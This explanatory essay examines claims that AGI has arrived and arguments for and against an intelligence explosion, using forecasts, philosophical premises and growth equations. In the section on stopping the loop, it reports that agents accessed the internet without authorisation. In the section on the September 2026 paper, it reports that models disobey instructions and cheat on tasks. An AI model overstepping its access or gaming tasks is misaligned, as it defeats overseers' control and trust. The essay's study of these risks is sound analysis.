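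The classical hypothesis is about as certain as a computer check can make it, but nobody yet has an explanation that a mathematician could follow. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expected that reaching human understanding would be arduous. The institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication and two years of scrutiny, and it has not decided whether an AI-assisted proof can win. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

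The checks also can't show who did what. Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, says that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. His account was published the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and no outsider has confirmed how the work was divided. The division matters for AGI because an AI that can choose a plan as well as carry it out could work without a great mathematician, rather than as an excellent tool for one. Claude does seem to have improved quickly. When Anthropic asked it to work on the hypothesis earlier, it found only a related result, and in August the company did not expect those methods to lead to a proof.

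Other claims from the same months have weaker support or a more complicated history:

- In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and also carries a Clay prize. OpenAI wrote its result fully in Lean, according to the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), but the Clay Mathematics Institute still refers to "claims" that somebody has settled the problem.
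- In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors.
- Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have also presented a proof about a variation of Navier–Stokes. On the same day as Alpöge's Riemann proof, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof of the hypothesis, after nearly 12 years of work without AI. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) describes both.

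The Navier–Stokes result shows how hard it can be to credit an AI with a discovery. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and started after hearing that rivals were close. Buckmaster said OpenAI reached its answer by the same route he and Alpöge had been following with AI tools. Critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had typed into its products, which OpenAI strongly denies. If the key idea came from people, the result is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, even if every line of the proof is correct.

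*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) argued that people would remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook them in perhaps the hardest of mental endeavours. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, disagreed. She compared the proof to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, a great achievement in helicopter technology but "nothing to do with mountaineering". Her objection is about the purpose of mathematics and doesn't count against the AI's capability.

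A better reason for caution is that mathematics suits present methods unusually well. A system can try an enormous number of arguments and use Lean to check which ones work. The agents whose papers researchers rejected had no such checker. The proof is strong evidence that AI can surpass people wherever a computer can check the result, but much weaker evidence about other work. The proof also came from a different system than Astra. A claim of generality has to be about one system, and nobody has shown that one model can do everything these two have done.

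### Who says that AGI has arrived

Jensen Huang's March 2026 declaration, as reported, included no scorable test, and his company sells AI chips. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks had made a more careful case a month earlier in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argued that people demand more of machines than of each other. No human is good at everything, and Einstein's inability to speak Mandarin would not have counted against his intelligence. On their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection or a human-like way of learning. They concluded that today's language models meet that standard.

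Their best argument is that if we judge a stranger to be intelligent after an hour of varied conversation, it seems arbitrary to refuse the same judgement to a machine that can hold such a conversation, pass a bar exam and debug a program. Events since February have helped their case. Critics who said AI could only recombine what it had read now have to explain how it learned games it had never seen and helped to prove a theorem nobody had proved before.

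But people can fill gaps in their abilities more independently than models can. Einstein could have learned Mandarin by living in Beijing for two years, while a language model that lacks a skill usually needs its developer to train it again. Chen and colleagues can reply that this concerns how a system acquires abilities, and that current models already have many. Chollet would say that intelligence is the ability to acquire new ones. Test scores can't settle the dispute because the two sides disagree about which scores matter.

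According to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the field's best-known critics, disputed in September that Astra was AGI. He has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike those in their training, so users can't infer from success on a test when to trust them. The large gap between METR's two horizons fits this argument well, but Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results fit it less well, because Astra solved nearly all the games with the adapter even though they are designed to be unfamiliar.

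ARC Prize would have the most to gain from announcing AGI on its own test, but it declines to do so. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra "a meaningful step change" in a comment on OpenAI's launch page. But ARC Prize had said before the results that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept to that afterwards. Its advance statement makes it less open to the charge of moving the goalposts, which sceptics can face when they reject each test that AI passes. ARC Prize is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

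Chen and colleagues seem right that present systems have a broad, general intelligence that no machine had ten years ago. The tipping-point argument uses a stricter definition, which requires matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks, including learning on the job and judging open-ended research. No published evidence shows that Astra or any other model meets that definition, but no one has shown that they can't, because much of what it requires hasn't been tested.

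### Forecasts in years

Forecasters put dates on different events, and headline writers tend to call all of them AGI. The table lists the main ones. Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, the AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, and "superforecasters" are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Where the table gives no percentage, the forecasters give the event a 50% chance of happening by the date shown.

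| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that an AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | 2050 |
| The same survey, superforecasters | The same | The same (80% likely) | 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests that includes imitating a person, school mathematics and an old video game | None | August 2028 |
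| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, one of its forecasters, 2026 | The leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| AI Impacts, survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
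| The same survey | Machines could fully automate every occupation | The same | 2116 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. The typical expert gives that an 80% chance, so the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it would pass 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines two medians that may come from different people. The forecast is also for when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it does, since experts still argue about whether it exists now.

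The AI Futures forecast is for an AI that can replace programmers, which might still be poor at law or management. The group expects AGI, which it defines as an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, to come later. The forecast dates assume that no government slows development, so a new law could make them wrong even if the group judged the technology correctly.

Metaculus's tests for AGI are too hard in one way and too easy in another. They require an AI to assemble a model car, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that robotics lags behind, so an AI might do most office work years before it could do this. The tests include nothing about long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass all of them and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI, which may make their predicted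 dates for AGI earlier than those of a more typical group.

The cleanest way to see how much of the spread comes from definitions is to compare answers from the same people. On Metaculus, moving from the weaker set of tests to the stronger adds four years. In the AI Impacts survey, moving from every task to every occupation adds 69 years, which must partly reflect how people respond to the wording. The choice of words can therefore matter a great deal, but it has no fixed effect that one could subtract.

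Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive even when they use the same definition. Experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey are only three years apart, but the typical expert puts a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using Metaculus's definition gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, which 80,000 Hours describes as much later than Metaculus's own forecast. FutureSearch has tried to avoid differences in definition by comparing only researchers who forecast roughly the same thing, the automation of most purely cognitive work. Its comparison includes only people who have published at least two precise forecasts, so it probably overrepresents those who expect AGI soon enough to keep writing about it.

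Many forecasts have moved earlier. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2026 superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2047 at about 40%, using a definition that is stricter about office work, though they are not the same group that answered in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast later after publishing *AI 2027*, but by November he had returned to 2027.

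The experts' record on shorter-term questions suggests that their timelines may still be too long. In April and May the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published the figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. But the horizon is measured mostly on software, which is only one part of an occupation-wide definition, and experts who were too cautious about programming aren't necessarily wrong about hospital managers. The survey ended in May and the Metaculus dates are from July, so neither reflects Astra's results or the Riemann proof.

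## Arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Step 3 is the claim that once somebody builds AGI, whether by one breakthrough or many small steps, AI would improve its successors ever faster. Step 4 is the claim that nothing would stop this soon. Good thought the intelligence explosion would follow "unquestionably". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers wrote out the premises Good had left unstated, and most later objections are easiest to understand as attacks on one of them.

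### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

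He argues for the first premise on the grounds that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to reproduce in a computer, and that evolution has already produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on people building the AI with an "extendible" method, one they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Parents can't extend ordinary reproduction to get a far cleverer child, but a company that has trained one neural network can usually train a larger one or improve the training method. The third premise applies the same reasoning to an AI+. Because it designs machines better than people do, it can design something better than people could have, including a better version of itself. That successor can then design a still better one, and so on.

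Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. So even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't establish the timescale of a few years that the tipping-point scenario requires.

### Where the argument fails without proportional gains

The third premise also needs what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. An AI that is 10% more intelligent than its makers should be able to design a successor about 10% more intelligent than itself. The table compares this with two other possibilities, with the intelligence of the human designers set at 100.

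| Generation | Proportional gains | Gains of constant size | Each gain half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 120 | 115 |
| 5 | 161 | 150 | 119 |
| 10 | 259 | 200 | just under 120 |
| 25 | 1,083 | 350 | just under 120 |

In every column, each machine designs a better one, as Good described, and the process can continue forever. When each gain is half the last, intelligence never reaches 120. When the gains stay the same size, intelligence grows without limit but never accelerates. Only proportional gains take it past ten times the human level within 25 generations. Those 25 generations take 250 years if each lasts ten years, or a little over six years if each lasts three months.

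Chalmers defended proportionality by comparing Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing helped to create the computer and the average person would have created nothing of importance. If anything, Chalmers expected a 10% gain in intelligence to lead to a further gain of more than 10%.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, replied that this is evidence about a single step close to the human level. The hypothesis requires growth to continue through many rounds, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence. He also gave reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas get harder to find, and keeping chip density doubling at the same rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in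 the early 1970s. A process can't go much faster than its slowest essential part. Enormous increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

Thorstad seems right that nobody has shown the growth would last that long. But the chip example weakens the argument less than it seems to. Density kept doubling because companies kept hiring researchers, and under step 3, AI would supply the extra researchers. His demand for extraordinary evidence also applies most strongly to the most extraordinary version of the claim. A prediction that AI progress will run ten times faster for two years and then level off requires far fewer rounds of growth than a prediction of AI++.

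### Objections to the loop itself

Walsh's 2016 paper contains six objections to an intelligence explosion, which differ a good deal in how much they would rule out. Everitt, Lea and Hutter collected several replies in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) and judged the objections "far from conclusive".

Walsh argues that faster chips alone won't make a machine more intelligent, just as a dog is unlikely ever to play chess however fast it thinks. That is true, but it doesn't refute most of step 3, because an AI that can already do research gets more done if it thinks faster. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's estimate that an AI might think up to a million times as fast as a person, which would let it do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. However, someone would still have to build an AI that can do research in the first place, and greater speed doesn't help with that.

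Walsh next asks why the runaway should start at the human level, which is only one region on a scale that begins somewhere around the cockroach. It also isn't clear whether a machine has to surpass the average human or the cleverest who ever lived. One answer is that only people can design new intelligence, but Walsh points out that this begs the question, since we may not be clever enough to design a machine that can take over the job. A better answer is that human researchers currently do the work of improving AI, and there are few of them, so the level at which a machine can replace them matters wherever it falls on the scale. Walsh himself allows that some level of intelligence might be a tipping point, so his objection is only to assuming that it is the human level.

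His "meta-intelligence" objection is that getting better at a task is different from getting better at improving, which would, if correct, rule out any acceleration. By 2016 neural networks had become very good at recognising speech, but this had not improved the method of training them, and every improvement in that method had taken people hard work. People likewise find it much easier to learn a new skill than to learn how to learn.

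Of the six objections, this one has weakened the most. A speech recogniser couldn't work on its own training method, but a coding agent can, because the method is a program. A narrower version still stands, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested managed the engineering but not the research. If choosing which ideas to try is a separate skill from carrying them out, AI could get much better at carrying them out while people continue to choose them for some time.

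Walsh's most serious objection is diminishing returns. Improvements often become harder after the early ones, which is how he arrives at the case in the last column of the table. The subject may also become more difficult as researchers go deeper, an effect that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake". If the difficulty rises faster than the AI's ability, the loop dies out, but if it rises more slowly, the loop still accelerates, though less than it would without diminishing returns.

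In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) proposed a way to tell whether progress would accelerate once AI does the research. They compared how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it has to grow. Suppose software becomes three times as efficient while the number of researchers doubles. If the researchers are AIs, the same chips can now run three times as many of them, though only twice as many were needed to produce the gain, so the next round of improvement goes faster. Eth and Davidson concluded that software probably does improve faster than research effort grows.

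They discuss a weakness in their comparison. Researchers' computing power for experiments also grew rapidly during those years, which may have produced some of the gains. Quantitative estimates of the loop vary widely. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, while an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

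Another objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so asking whether it grows ever faster makes no sense. Walsh notes that even with a single measure, the answer depends on the scale. A score that goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 grows ever faster, but its logarithm rises steadily from 1 to 2 to 3. Chalmers had anticipated some of this. His argument doesn't rely on a general measure of intelligence, only on some ability, most obviously skill at AI research, that helps create systems with more of the same ability and is linked to other abilities people care about.

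This saves the argument but adds the link as a separate premise. An AI could become very good at training models that do well on tests, yet no better at curing diseases. In the podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson explains why he doesn't expect such a gap between the laboratory and the world to stop the process. If the gap did appear, it would mainly count against step 5, because runaway progress in AI research could still happen inside the laboratory.

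### Objections that only set a limit

Walsh's two remaining objections are that physics limits any thinking machine and that other limits may emerge from complexity, just as people seem unable to maintain more than 100 to 250 stable relationships. He adds that we have no reason to think human intelligence is either near such a limit or far below it.

People who take an intelligence explosion seriously disagree about how far it could go. One estimate discussed on the Forethought podcast is that an ideal learner would resemble a brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. James Tillman, one of the speakers, doubts this estimate because it extrapolates a scaling law a very long way. But a limit on AI's abilities would have to be quite low to matter for the tipping-point scenario. If AI could become only slightly better than the best researchers, there would be little room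 for an explosion. If the limit were a thousand times higher, the explosion would end only after it had done most of what people hope or fear.

The objection from computational complexity is similar. For some problems the work doubles with every item added, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items. Other problems can't be solved by any computer, however fast. Walsh concedes that these results are mostly about worst cases and that good approximations are usually enough for AI. Delivery companies, for example, plan good routes without finding the best possible ones. To block step 3, someone would have to show that even good approximations are out of reach when the problem is designing a better AI. The steady improvement of the last decade suggests that they aren't, at least so far.

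Data and hardware could make an AI's intelligence level off sooner. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* models the growth of intelligence I as dI/dt = O/R, where O is the effort that goes into improving the AI and R is its resistance to improvement, or "recalcitrance". If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) points out that recalcitrance might rise too. If it also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate instead of exponentially.

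Benthall then looked at prediction, which science, hacking and persuasion all require. A program that predicts by using data to revise probabilities can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, but only up to what its hardware allows. It can start from better assumptions, but without data it has no intelligent way to choose them. It can also get more informative data, which has no known limit, but it has to collect that data from the outside world. He concluded that a machine can't improve much by rewriting its own algorithms, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who has access to data.

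Benthall's argument works well against the old picture of an isolated program becoming a superintelligence. It is weaker against a company's AI, which already has data centres, customers and the internet. Even if there is a ceiling on speed, present software may be far below it, and developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Much of that progress comes from better network designs, which work rather like better starting assumptions, and researchers find them by testing designs on data. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two loops besides the one in software: AI could design better chips, and it could help to produce more of them. These loops would be slower because they require building factories. Benthall calls his case "not a decisive argument", and it is probably best taken as a reason to expect the software loop to slow down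 when it outruns its supply of chips and data.

A related objection is that experiments take time no matter who runs them. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models an agent that picks the best available experiment with some probability and otherwise picks at random. If one idea in ten is good, an agent that picks the best experiment 10% of the time succeeds in 19% of its tests, and one that does so 90% of the time succeeds in 91%, so the cleverer agent makes discoveries only about five times as often. This advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but it can't exceed a factor of nine. In the simulations, even an agent that always chose the best experiment took about 95 times as long when tests were slow as when they were fast.

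The limit of nine comes from the 10% that Luuk assigned to the ordinary agent, a figure nobody has measured. The model also leaves out the possibility that a clever agent could invent a quicker test. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital work, and AI research is mostly digital. The objection therefore applies more to how soon an explosion would produce new drugs or materials than to whether it would happen.

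### The September 2026 paper

The newest full statement of the case is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. Pachocki and Clark can see evidence that outsiders can't, but their companies benefit when people believe that AI will soon become immensely powerful.

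The argument by Chan, Winter and colleagues starts from the observation that AI is taking over AI research, and it doesn't require a definition of general intelligence. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Only a few thousand people do frontier AI research, but a company can run as many copies of an AI as its chips allow. The researchers estimate that once AI reaches expert level, a single developer's existing computing power could run AIs that do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Those AIs would help build better successors, which would enlarge the workforce again. The researchers think preliminary evidence suggests that this loop could overcome both diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks.

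According to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), a Hungarian report on the paper, progress in some models is ten times faster about 18 months after full automation. At that speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The authors call an intelligence explosion far from certain. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists what they think could prevent it: too little computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) adds that models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks. The authors think the explosion hasn't begun, but that the newest systems are probably approaching the point where it would.

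A large model takes three months or more to train. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, two and a half years' worth of progress would have to happen during a single training run. To reach that pace, developers would have to find methods that make the runs much shorter, or get most of their progress from smaller models and improvements to existing ones, neither of which is impossible.

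Several of the older objections do little to weaken this version of the argument. The dog example doesn't apply, because the argument relies on many copies of a system that can already do research. The threshold is expert skill at one occupation, so nobody has to explain why the human level is special in general. Walsh's point about improving at improvement is weaker now that there is evidence that AI does a growing share of that work. The ceilings matter less too, because an explosion here means years of progress compressed into months or less, and a tenfold speed-up that later levelled off would qualify. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes a true explosion from progress that only becomes some multiple faster and from gains that quickly fizzle out. The distinction is important for theory, but a government facing ten years of AI progress in one year might not care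 much about it.

The paper's answer to the problem of diminishing returns is explicitly preliminary, and two critics have given reasons to doubt it. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds little to the ability to solve harder ones. If so, a million AI researchers would contribute far less than their number suggests. However, his data come from today's models, and he admits there are fewer experiments than he would like.

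The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to an earlier step in the argument. Handing tasks to AI doesn't automate a whole process, and automating a process doesn't guarantee faster progress, let alone an explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan expects people to remain the bottleneck because they will keep the work that nobody can specify as a task. If he is right, there would be no large acceleration as long as AI can't do that work. His argument gives less reason to rule one out after that, and he himself wants regulators to focus on the fully closed loop.

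Christiano (2026) takes the opposing view in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff, but now thinks much faster gains are likely within a year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. But the comparison with mathematics is imperfect, because nobody can check a new training method as completely as a computer checks a proof.

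### Whether anyone would stop it

The limits on data, chips and experiments could slow the loop even if nobody chose to slow it. Step 4 also depends on people's choices, which Chalmers covered with the phrase "absent defeaters". He thought intelligent beings might well decide not to build their successors, or might stop others from building them.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its agents accessed the internet without authorisation, Stan reports. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to make such interruptions easier, with auditors inside the companies, a limit on how much capabilities may grow in a given period, and the means to shut down particular experiments. They also warn, according to Exame, that badly written rules could let a government restrain every company except its favourite.

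So people can interrupt the loop, and step 4 is false if it means that nothing can. But it is doubtful whether they would act early enough and together, since a pause at one company doesn't bind its rivals. The paper warns, "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." That is a reason to prepare before knowing whether the sceptics are right about diminishing returns.

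### What AI researchers make of the argument

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and asked 299 of them to assess the argument for an intelligence explosion. They asked this group to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development and, within less than five years, makes technological progress more than ten times faster. The median respondent gave this argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, the same range as in 2016 and 2022.

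The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* states that 53% of respondents thought an explosion at least 50% likely, but that figure apparently includes everyone who chose "about even chance", an answer that could mean a probability as low as 41%. Other answers in the survey suggest that researchers expected progress to accelerate, but not immediately. The median estimate of the chance of explosive progress was 20% within two years of the arrival of such machines and 80% within thirty.

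The survey also asked what would have happened if various inputs to AI had been halved over the past decade. Respondents thought a slower fall in computing costs would have hurt progress most, and less effort from researchers or less progress in algorithms would have hurt it least. This favours Benthall, because automation would add research effort, one of the inputs respondents considered least important. But Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question, and respondents thought all the inputs had mattered.

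Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, and they answered before AI agents were doing much research. They also gave even odds of AI being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI announced a solution to one Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, after only three. If the solution holds up, the respondents were too cautious about mathematics, but that wouldn't show whether they were wrong about the feedback loop, or in which direction.

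*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff have seen more of the unreleased systems, which could explain the difference. But people who expect an explosion are also more likely to choose to work at these companies, and 25 interviews can't separate the two explanations.

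## When feedback becomes runaway growth

Whether AI that improves AI would speed up or fade depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Economists who model this usually start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A measures how good AI software is, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and k sets the overall pace. The returns exponent, r, determines how much a better AI speeds up research. When A doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast, which is about 1.7 times if r is 0.8, 2 times if r is 1, and about 2.3 times if r is 1.2.

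### A worked example

Suppose A is 1 at the start and k is 1 per year.

| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With r = 1, A grows exponentially, doubling about every eight months. With r = 0.8, the first doubling takes about nine months and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before. A still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

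With r = 1.2, the first doubling takes just under eight months and each later one takes 87% as long as the one before. The times for infinitely many doublings add up to exactly five years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. So A passes every finite number before the end of year five, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

No real process could follow the last column to the end. By year 4.9, A would be above 300 million and doubling in less than five days, while a large training run takes months. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. People in the field expect something the equation omits, such as the supply of hardware or data, to limit growth before then.

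The equation can still be useful up to that point, just as an exponential describes bacteria multiplying in a dish until food runs short. Suppose A can't rise above 1,000. It would get there in 3.7 years with r = 1.2, 6.9 years with r = 1, and 14.9 years with r = 0.8. So the value of r matters a great deal even if A never becomes infinite.

### Where r comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces new technology:

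dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If researchers sometimes do the same work or get in each other's way, λ is lower, and at 0.7 twice as many make progress only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the team stays the same size, A's percentage growth rate falls to 71% of its previous value each time A doubles.

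With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, growth slows down. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, and A measures how efficiently the software uses them. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting CA in place of L gives A^λ multiplied by A^(1−β), which is A^(1+λ−β). Therefore:

r = 1 + λ − β

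If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, as in the last column of the table. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8. Progress accelerates when λ is larger than β, because the extra researchers then speed up progress more than the harder ideas slow it down.

Many authors use r for the ratio λ/β rather than for the exponent in dA/dt = kA^r. The dividing line is 1 in both cases, since λ/β is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but the values usually differ. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.4, so putting a published ratio into the equation would normally give the wrong speed.

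This derivation describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Ord regards it as roughly a lower bound, because the AIs could also spend some effort making themselves more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects to counting researchers this way, because the usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that implication is wrong, the equation may overestimate what extra copies of a mediocre AI would add and underestimate what a more able AI would add.

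### Published estimates

When technology and research effort have both grown at steady rates, λ/β equals the technology's growth rate divided by the effort's growth rate. Eth and Davidson's comparison relies on this equality. In the earlier example, where software efficiency tripled while the number of researchers doubled, the ratio is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the ratio for three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports their 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The data favour acceleration, but only the last interval is entirely above 1, so they don't rule out that progress would fade in the other two subfields.

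That paper forecasts a tenfold speed-up in about a year and a half, using the averages of these estimates, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. These averages make r about 1.39, so each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 17 months, after which progress is a little more than ten times as fast.

The value of λ looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while Jones's account of duplicated effort allows at most twice as fast. This is possibly because Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a subfield, which may have missed other contributors. Reducing λ to 1 while keeping the ratio the same lowers r to 1.28, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months. The forecast still holds after that correction, but it would fail if the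 ratio were below 1.

The ratio could be wrong in either direction. As with Eth and Davidson's comparison, some of the apparent software progress may have come from extra chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining and better tools for agents, which would make them too low. Economists have also tested these equations mainly on industries that grow by a few percent a year.

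Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop already sustains itself with people still doing part of the work. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both triple each year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. For AI alone to supply the next tripling of effort, those 7 points would have to make AI research three times as productive, which requires a productivity gain of about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. On these figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

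This result can't settle the question because it reverses when one disputed input changes. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. If everything else stayed the same, that figure would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, and the loop would already sustain itself. They describe their calculation as very rough.

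Feedback loops are also possible outside software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes progress in other fields of research, with higher economic output paying for more research. In a simple simulation where software research is fully automated and 5% of research in other fields is automated, the equations reach a singularity within six years.

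### Why r may not stay constant

A constant λ means that doubling the number of researchers always helps by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a billion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. AI research has similar sequences, since much of a training run consists of calculations that depend on earlier results.

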